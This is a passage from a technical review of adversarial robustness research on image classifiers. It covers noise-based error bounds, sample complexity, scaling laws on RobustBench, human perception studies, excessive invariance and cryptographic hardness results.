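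The same experiment with test points would have shown nothing unusual. A test point lies in a random direction, so moving it to the other sphere gives a random point there, and the network classifies nearly all such points correctly. Training points differ because the network has been fitted to them.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* explains this mathematically for infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only bias, a trainable constant, is at the output. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate along any straight line from the centre, starting from the same value, c, in every direction. Training fits the output to 1 at each inner training point and to −1 at each outer one.

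With radii of 1 and 1.11, an output of 1 at an inner training point becomes 1.11 − 0.11c when the point is moved to the outer sphere. The new output should be negative, which requires c to be above about 10.1. For outer points moved inwards, c must be above about 9.1. Since c is the same for all points, the network misclassifies every moved point when c is low and none when c is high. More training data or a larger output bias raises c, and the problem then disappears.

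The paper concludes that the failure comes from this dataset, where only the distance from the centre matters, and doesn't carry over directly to others. The failure is also weak evidence about robustness. The errors are 0.11 from training points, but in 100 dimensions a fresh inner point is typically about 1.1 from the nearest of 65,536 training points, so a small perturbation of a fresh point may never reach them. Still, a network can misclassify as many points as it was trained on without any effect on its test error.

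### From error in noise to the nearest error

Random noise moves an image off the data manifold, so testing on noisy images can reveal mistakes that testing on clean images misses. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the error rate on noisy images predicts how far away adversarial examples are. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image and assume that the true label stays the same.

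Suppose that, around a given image, the classifier's errors fill a half-space whose flat boundary is at a distance d.

1. A noisy copy is an error if the noise carries it further than d towards the boundary.
2. Only the part of the noise in that one direction matters. It is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has.
3. The share of noisy copies that are errors is therefore μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ).

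Solving for d gives

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further away, at about 5.5 (σ√3072). So if random changes of size 5.5 cause errors 1% of the time, a chosen change less than a twentieth as large can cause one too. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

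As on the spheres, a large distance to the nearest error requires an extremely low error rate. With the same noise, a distance of 1 requires an error rate below 1 in 10²³.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error lies at a distance of 2.33 times that noise level. The measured distance was close to the prediction for most images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for ordinary networks and for those trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

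For an individual image, the distance to the nearest error predicted from the error rate in noise can be far off. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the region with that label were a half-space, it would begin about 0.25 from the panda, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.19. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so the "indri" region is not a half-space unless the network gave that many of them the label.

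### Where the link with noise breaks

For clean images, the formula assumes that the errors form a half-space. Suppose instead that a classifier's only errors are the 1% of noisy copies furthest from the original. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the nearest error is 5.7 from the clean image, whereas the formula gives 0.23. Conversely, a very thin region of errors close to the image would contain almost no noisy copies but would still make the classifier easy to fool. Low error under noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness around clean images.

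If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the copies are within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds whatever the shape of the error set, and Ford and colleagues found that five networks came close to this limit. The inequality implies that no classifier can be robust on noisy images unless its error under that noise is tiny, but it does not directly apply to images without noise.

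MNIST is an exception. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists ℓ∞ changes on MNIST but performs worse than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

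The network seems to achieve this by rounding each pixel to black or white. An ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past a threshold at 0.5, so rounding removes the change. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past the threshold, and rounding then turns them white. Ford and colleagues reasonably treat this as overfitting to one norm, but it still contradicts their conclusion that a model can't be robust in the worst case until it is perfectly robust to random corruption.

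They also suggest measuring error under noise to check new defences. Several published defences for ImageNet had only made attacks harder to run, without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check is quick and would have exposed these defences, but it would also have rejected the MNIST network, which is robust in its own norm.

### Is lower test error the cheapest route?

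Evidence from images suggests that lowering clean error does not bring robustness. When Stutz and colleagues used ordinary training on up to 160 times more data, clean error fell but ordinary robustness did not visibly improve. Lowering clean error does improve robustness on the spheres and in the linear model, where the attack and the test cover the same directions.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attacks, but less than adversarial training did. It also slightly lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images, from 75.9% to 74.2% at the noise level they mainly used. Adding noise takes almost no extra computation, whereas adversarial training has to generate attacks throughout training. Stutz and colleagues' version, which takes 40 attack steps on half of the images, requires roughly 20 times as much computation as normal training.

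Neither method improves generalisation across the board, as Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results on corrupted images show.

| Training | Average over corruptions | Speckle noise | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 62.8% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 41.5% |

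Low error on noisy images is also hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Noise training therefore gives some robustness for little compute, but it doesn't replace adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, though more data can partly recover the loss. On the font dataset, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

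## How far more data and computation have raised robust accuracy

Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks became harder to fool when trained on more images. These networks needed to generalise better, meaning to have low robust error on new images. A large network can learn to resist attacks on nearly all of its training images and still fail on about half of new ones. Researchers have responded with more data, larger networks and much more computation.

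### One sample for accuracy, several for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of training samples needed for accuracy with the number needed for robustness. Its main example has two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each coordinate of a sample has noise with standard deviation σ, which may grow like the fourth root of d.

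Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4.8. A single coordinate identifies the class only 58% of the time. The learner takes one labelled sample, multiplies it by its label (+1 or −1), and uses the result as the weights w. It classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. Most of w is noise, but the errors in different coordinates largely cancel in the sum, so the clean error is about 1%.

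Under attack, the noise in w no longer cancels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε shifts each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because of the noise, the weights average about 3.9 in absolute value, so a budget of 0.25 removes about 3,000 from a score that averages 3,072, and the robust error is about one half. Averaging five labelled samples removes enough noise to bring the robust error below 1%.

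Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for robustness at a fixed budget ε grows roughly as √d, while one sample is enough for accuracy at any d. Up to constants, robustness requires between ε²√d/log d and ε²√d samples. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm.

1. Suppose that the coordinates of θ are themselves random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After n samples, the learner's best guess for a coordinate is typically about √n/σ in size, as long as n is much smaller than σ².
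2. The largest of the d guesses is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size. If even that is below ε, the attacker can subtract the entire guess from inputs in one class and add it to inputs in the other.
3. What remains of θ is, as far as the learner can tell, equally likely to point in either direction. Attacked inputs from the two classes then look the same, so any classifier is right only half of the time.

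The attack works when the number of samples n is below about ε²σ²/(2 ln d), where σ² grows like √d. At ε = 0.25, with σ growing from 4.8 in proportion to the fourth root of d, this threshold exceeds one sample only above about a million dimensions. The theorem therefore shows how the number of samples required grows with d, but gives little idea of how many are needed for small images.

A robust classifier exists in this model, since using θ as the weights gives almost no robust error at a budget of 0.25. The difficulty is that the learner has too little information about θ. A learner with prior knowledge could need fewer samples, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may also be less noisy than the model assumes.

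### A model where thresholding removes the gap

In their other model, each coordinate is either 1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. The two classes have opposite templates, and each coordinate of a sample matches its class's template with a probability somewhat above one half.

With 784 pixels and a 64% chance of a match, one labelled picture again gives a clean error of about 1%. Changing every pixel by 0.083, about 4% of the range from −1 to 1, raises the error of a linear classifier based on that picture to one half. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every linear classifier needs many more labelled pictures to be robust than to be accurate. But rounding each pixel to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first needs only one labelled picture to be robust too.

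MNIST digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of a network, it needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Even with ordinary training, the network came close to the best published robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values.

They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack budget, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training budgets. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took considerably more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still rising.

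A network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified nearly all the training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was 87% and its robust accuracy was 47%, the best published robust accuracy at the time. Schmidt and colleagues inferred that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. The 50-point gap in robust accuracy between training and test images supports this inference, but a training method that uses the images badly could also cause the gap.

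### From 47% to 74% on CIFAR-10

In the Gaussian model, a learner with one labelled sample can label unlabelled samples with about 1% error and then average them all. This suggests that unlabelled images could supply much of the data needed for robustness, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose when researchers added them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks such results using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older copy of the table, which lists a 2019 network trained with unlabelled images at 59.53% robust accuracy. By October 2020, the leaderboard's best entry had reached 65.87% with a WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give the network's depth and width). A smaller WideResNet-28-10 from the same month reached 62.76%.

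Researchers then used generative models to produce millions of new images in the style of CIFAR-10, and added these to the originals for adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the most, 300 million, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

| Year | Main ingredient | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training on the original images | 47% |
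| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Up to 50 million generated images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 73.7% |

The 2018 figure was measured with a weaker attack, so the true improvement is probably somewhat larger than 27 points. The factors behind the improvement overlap, because later networks were usually larger as well.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. A generator that has seen only the 50,000 training images can't add any information about the classes beyond what those images and its built-in assumptions provide. So either the original images contain more usable information than direct adversarial training extracts, or the generator's design supplies the kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues thought might help.

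Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% first. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, the latest published in 2024. The lack of newer models may be due to researchers losing interest in the benchmark as well as the difficulty of the problem.

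On CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images among 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66%.

ImageNet results usually use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a Swin-L network with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it could be off by about three points. It is probably not the record, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports new highs on ImageNet from adversarially training very large networks on web-scale data.

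### A scaling law for robustness

To test how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images each. They used seven versions of the generated data, which differed in quality as measured by FID. This score measures how far the statistics of generated images depart from those of real ones, and 0 means no measurable difference.

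They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. In the full version, B and E also depend on the FID, so better images lower E.

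The formula gives the best N and D for a fixed amount of computation. As computation increases, the two should grow at about the same rate if the generated images are good. By that standard, earlier researchers had used too few images and networks that were too large. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.59%, about a percentage point higher.

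Their record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They extrapolate to perfect generated images and predict that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

The estimate of the computation needed seems a reasonable warning that simply enlarging these networks won't solve the problem. The ceiling is much less certain, because it lies up to nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three formulas. Two include a floor on the loss, which they put at 0.56 and 0.55 for one of the generators. The third, a plain power law without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 for the same generator at 10²⁵ operations, already below both floors.

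Even if the ceiling is correct, it applies only to networks of this type trained in this way. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better training algorithms and architectures to help.

### Testing people on the images that fooled the network

To test whether the ceiling reflects a real limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions, then the originals. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, also classified the attacked versions.

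The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25% higher on the originals. Assuming they would have been right on every image that the network withstood, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, compared with 85.31% for GPT-4 on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues take the match between human accuracy of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling as support for both, but there are several reasons to doubt this. They tested only three people, all colleagues. Roughly a third of these people's errors would have occurred without any attack, because pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to recognise. And the attacks targeted the network, so the figure shows only how often a change that fools the network also misleads a person. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how people would do if attacked directly.

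Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, because none of the four labellers recognised the original class with confidence and at most one got it right. For 39% of these, or about 280, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had apparently turned one recognisable object into another without changing any colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255.

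### Human vision as an existence proof

According to the earlier argument from human vision, people show that a robust classifier can exist. That argument is also the main reason to think robust accuracy could rise well above 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues' test gives it some support, since the three people were usually right even on images that the most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) provided some of the best-known evidence against it. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images built to fool networks without robust training can also fool people who have limited time to look. The same images don't mislead people who can look for longer, so these are real human errors. They suggest that human vision at a quick glance shares some of the networks' weaknesses. Human vision with enough time could still serve as the existence proof, though it may use more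 processing per image than a standard classifier does.

Later studies found effects without a time limit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who showed that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution photographs can mislead people, especially when the attacked network was robustly trained. They also cite Guo and colleagues (2022), who found that neurons in the primate visual system respond to adversarial perturbations.

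Whether such results count against human robustness depends on what the true label is. If nearly everyone who looks carefully at an altered picture of a dog sees a cat, it is more natural to say that it has become a picture of a cat than that everyone is wrong. The result then shows that the perturbation budget is large enough to change the true label, and human vision can still serve as an existence proof of robustness at smaller budgets.

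A harder problem for the existence proof is that nobody can attack a person as thoroughly as they can attack a network. An attacker can compute how each pixel affects a network's output, but can't do this for a person and has to design the attack on a network instead. A network tested only with attacks designed for other networks would also look more robust than it is.

Reznik and colleagues show that even robust networks are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

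Each picture was made using two of the four networks, and exactly one of the two agrees with each person's choice, so the average agreement has to be 50%. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made using it, which shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest. A better test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

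These pictures aren't small perturbations of photographs, so the study doesn't measure robust error. It shows that a network can be robust and still draw the boundaries between classes differently from people. Attacks designed for networks may therefore miss the small changes that would confuse people most. Human vision is still good evidence that there are much more robust classifiers than today's at small perturbation budgets, but it doesn't show what the best possible robust accuracy is.

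### Budgets large enough to change the class

A defence can also be too insensitive to changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this with a network they could run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 numbers that determine the ImageNet label and many more that the classifier ignores. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

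Those changes had no size limit, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same failure occurs within ordinary limits. The researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. Their automated method took a test digit, searched the training set for a similar image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit as close to that image as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

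| ℓ∞ budget | Class changed, automated method | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They ran these images through a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the automated images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but for many of the altered digits, people would call the guaranteed answer wrong.

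Rounding pixels to black or white, which works well in Schmidt and colleagues' second model, has the same weakness. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.49 can fade the white strokes of the digit 1 to 0.51 and draw the strokes of a 4 on the black background at 0.49. A person sees the two digits with almost equal strength, but only the 1 remains after rounding. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows similar pairs of images, which a person sees as different digits but which become identical after rounding.

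A network can become this insensitive without losing test accuracy because MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. The in-between images that would expose the mistake hardly ever occur. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in such a tidy dataset, features with no real connection to the class can predict it. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8, and it can stay much the same even when the image changes a lot.

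They also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and the networks agreed with people on fewer of the altered digits as the budget rose. Their comparison with an undefended network is weaker evidence. At a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose class had changed, and the adversarially trained one on none. But the comparison involved only about 20 digits, and in an earlier version of the study the undefended network had also agreed with people on none.

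The underlying difficulty is that no norm matches human judgement. If the nearest image that people assign to another class is at distance r from a photograph, a classifier that keeps its label beyond r is wrong about that image. But if its robustness stops at r, larger changes that people consider meaningless may still fool it. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal ℓ2 size to a photograph of a goldfinch, one imperceptible and the other replacing the bird with a pineapple. They prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would be perfect.

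The size of change needed to alter what people see varies between photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences had aimed for robustness at 32/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that even the usual limit of 8/255 is too large for a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

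### What a score of 100% would mean

Perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 is strictly possible, although Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that it isn't. Benchmarks compare the answer on the attacked image with the label of the original, so a classifier scores 100% if it labels every original correctly and no attack within the budget changes its answer. Yang and colleagues reached 99.99% on the CIFAR-10 test set at almost the same budget by letting networks train on the test images. But a classifier with such a score would still call a picture "horse" after the attack had made it look like something else.

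A classifier that agreed with people would change its answer on such a picture, which the benchmark would count as a failure. If about 280 of the 10,000 test images can change class in this way, that classifier could score at most about 97%. The maximum may be lower, because an attack aimed at people would probably find more such images.

One remedy is to use a smaller budget. Bartoldson and colleagues prefer to remove the invalid images. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The correction favours their network, because they looked for invalid images only among the ones it misclassified. A more robust network would fail on different images, so its developers would need new human judgements to decide which to remove.

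After this correction, the network is still 17 points behind the estimate for people. Its original 73.71% is also below the limit of roughly 82% that Zhang and Evans estimated for classifiers that make errors like those of 2021 models. Invalid images make 100% the wrong target, but they account for only a small part of the network's failures.

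## Why a robust classifier may exist and still not be found

Ordinary training produces fragile classifiers even for tasks that have a robust one, such as the two concentric spheres, so we can't tell from a fragile classifier alone whether the data or the training is at fault. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples. Later work added a fifth, and *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs tasks for two of the five reasons.

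| Possible situation | A task known to be like this |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Fawzi and colleagues' images from a smooth generator |
| A robust classifier exists but takes too long to run | Degwekar and colleagues' task with a hard function |
| It runs fast, but learning it takes too much data | Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian classes |
| It runs fast and a modest sample is enough, but training takes too long | Bubeck and colleagues' task with hidden directions |
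| A fast training method exists, but nobody has found it | None, by definition |

"Too long" means that the running time grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. Degwekar and colleagues warn that this is a coarse measure. A method can be fast enough by this definition and still be useless in practice, for instance if it needs the 10³⁰ operations that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

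Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is the less likely obstacle. Suppose a robust classifier is on a long list of candidates. A learner can attack every candidate on a sample and keep the one that fails least often. The sample must be large enough that no bad candidate looks good by luck, but the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2ⁿ candidates with n = 3,072, getting a robust error within five percentage points of the best takes a sample on the order of 100,000 examples. But the list has about 10⁹²⁵ entries, so nobody could test them all.

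### A task made from a secret key

Degwekar and colleagues built a task whose inputs are strings of bits. The task is trivial to learn, but it becomes practically impossible to learn when an attacker may flip some of the bits.

1. Pick a secret key k at random. The key selects a function F that turns any string into a single bit. Anyone who has the key can compute F quickly. To anyone else its outputs look like coin tosses, and no efficient method can predict the output for a new string.
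2. To make an input of class 0, draw a random string x and attach F(x). For class 1, attach the opposite bit. Telling the classes apart now requires predicting F(x).
3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy, so a decoder can recover the original string even after someone has changed some of the bits.
4. Put one more bit in front that states the class.

A classifier that reads the first bit makes no errors on clean inputs, and any learner will find it. A robust classifier also exists. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and uses the key to check which class the string belongs to. It gives the right answer even after an attacker has changed an eighth of the bits.

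A learner without the key can't find this classifier. The attacker can set the first bit to 0 on every input by flipping at most one bit. The learner then faces the problem in step 2, where no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

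Each labelled input reveals one output of F, which rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a few hundred inputs give the learner enough information to identify a 256-bit key. But finding that key by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) attempts.

A small change gives a task whose robust classifier is too slow to run. Degwekar and colleagues replace F with a function that no efficient method can compute, even with a key. A robust classifier still exists, because someone with unlimited time could decode the string and compute the function.

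Bubeck and colleagues' earlier construction uses real numbers instead of bits. The two classes differ only along a few hidden directions, where their values cluster at alternating positions, like the teeth of two interlocking combs. These positions make the mean, the variance and many other averages match those of a normal distribution. One extra coordinate reveals the class, but a small change to the input can erase that information. A method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many of them to find a robust classifier. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only such methods.

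### How artificial these tasks are

Both constructions combine an easy but fragile clue with a problem so hard that, without the clue, no efficient learner could classify the data accurately even without an attacker. Photographs also contain fragile clues, as Ilyas and colleagues showed, but the robust patterns in them are not hidden the way encrypted messages are. People learn those patterns, and adversarial training finds many of them.

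Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, one can use the task to build a one-way function. If the task has a few further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. The researchers would be very surprised if a natural task such as sorting images could be used to build cryptography. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient method can probably find it.

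This argument applies only to an extreme kind of hardness, where one efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. The best networks have a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so CIFAR-10 is not hard in this sense. Going from 74% to 95% could still be very hard, even if that difficulty could not be used to build a new encryption scheme. Bubeck and colleagues regard hardness for natural distributions as the most important question their work leaves open, and they point out that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

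### Simple rules and a few flipped bits

Learning can also fail for very simple rules, even with unlimited computing power. Gourdeau and colleagues show that whether it fails depends on how one defines robust error and how many bits the attacker may flip.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, even a perfect classifier can fail on every input, as in the earlier example where the true label is a string's first bit. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition.

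Even then, a learner can fail against a single flipped bit if the data may follow any distribution. The only exceptions are sets with just one rule, or with two rules that disagree on every input. The proof generalises the earlier example of two bits that always agree. It uses two rules and a distribution under which samples almost never show a difference between them, although a fixed share of inputs are one flip away from a string where they disagree. On such a string, any classifier is wrong under one rule or the other. More computation can't help, because the samples don't contain the information needed to tell which rule is correct.

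When the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, whether a learner can find a robust classifier depends on how many bits the attacker can flip. Suppose the label is 1 only if 40 particular bits are all 1. About one string in a trillion has this label, so a learner with a million samples sees only the label 0 and can't tell which 40 bits matter. But a typical string has about 20 of those bits set to 1. An attacker with 20 flips can therefore change more than half of all strings into strings whose true label is 1, and the learner can't tell which strings those are. An attacker with five flips could do this to fewer than one string in a million, so a classifier that always answers 0 would be almost perfectly robust.

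Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind, a learner needs only a moderate number of samples if the attacker can make fewer than about log n flips, but no moderate number is enough if the attacker can make more. Diochnos and colleagues' theorem involves far more flips, √n, but it is about how far an attacker can magnify the errors of a given classifier, not whether a learner can find a good one.

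A learner avoids this problem if it can request labels for strings it chooses. It starts from a string of all ones, turns off one bit at a time, and records whether the label changes. After n queries, it has identified the rule exactly. Adversarial training on images does something similar without requesting labels, by relying on the assumption that a slightly perturbed photograph keeps its label. Where that assumption is right, training effectively has correct labels for inputs that are not in the data.

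### Networks with random weights

A network has adversarial examples even before training, when its weights are random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves this for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image.

Daniely's main theorem covers networks whose first layer is convolutional, with random weights that have no preferred direction, as in ordinary Gaussian initialisation. There can be any number of later layers, of any width, but reversing the sign of a unit's input must reverse the sign of its output. Let d be the number of values at each position. For any fixed input, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), some change of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length flips the sign of the network's output. A companion theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth if every layer has enough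 values per position.

The proof applies concentration of measure to the weights instead of the data. Rotating the input has the same effect on a random network as rotating its first-layer weights, and every rotation of those weights is equally likely. Because the units compute odd functions, exactly half of all rotated versions of the input give a positive output (leaving aside outputs of zero). In high dimensions, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite output, and a small rotation moves the input only slightly. The argument does not depend on where the input came from, so the vulnerability would be the same for photographs, static or any other input.

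The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. If the first layer takes all 3,072 values of a small colour picture as input, setting τ to 10 guarantees a successful change of 18% of the picture's length with a probability of 91%. For a picture whose values are all 0.5, that is about 23 steps out of 255 per value. A real convolutional network takes three colour values at each position, and with d that small the bound exceeds the picture's length and guarantees nothing. A random network is also useless as a classifier, so its fragility matters only if some of it remains after training.

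### Directions that training leaves alone

Training can leave part of a network's random initialisation unchanged, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi show in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). Suppose all the training data lie in a flat subspace and so do not vary at all in many input directions. Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the weights move only within the subspace and keep their random starting values in every unused direction. Like the weight on the always-black corner pixel in the earlier linear example, these leftover values are harmless until an attacker changes the input in one of those directions.

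Melamed and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a linear subspace. Only the first-layer weights are trained. They prove that a single direction outside the subspace can be used to change the network's answer on every input in it, though the distance needed depends on the input. If the data leave half of the dimensions unused, and a quarter of the hidden units are active and push towards the opposite answer, that distance is at most 64 times the network's output. Training practically stops once the outputs reach a size that depends only on the logarithm of the dimension n. For inputs of length √n, the distance therefore becomes small relative to the input as n grows.

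This means little unless n is very large. With an output of 1, the bound is 64, which is longer than the input until n passes 4,096. The theorem also requires far more unused directions than hidden units. In 3,072 dimensions, it covers at most eight hidden units, even if nearly every direction is unused. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof, and their experiments with larger networks and with MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions show the same effect.

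One simple remedy is to start from much smaller random weights, so that less remains in the unused directions. Another is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, just as a penalty on large weights works for the black pixel. In the experiments, smaller starting weights made attacks outside the subspace much harder but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

These remedies also suggest that leftover weights are not the main problem for photographs. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common for image networks, about 87,000 training steps shrink these weights by the factor of 78 that Melamed and colleagues' guarantee requires at n = 3,072. Researchers often train for roughly that long, and the networks are still easy to fool. Real images also don't lie exactly in a subspace. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95%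 of the variation, but the images still vary a little along the others, so training does affect the weights in those directions.

### When training prefers the fragile network

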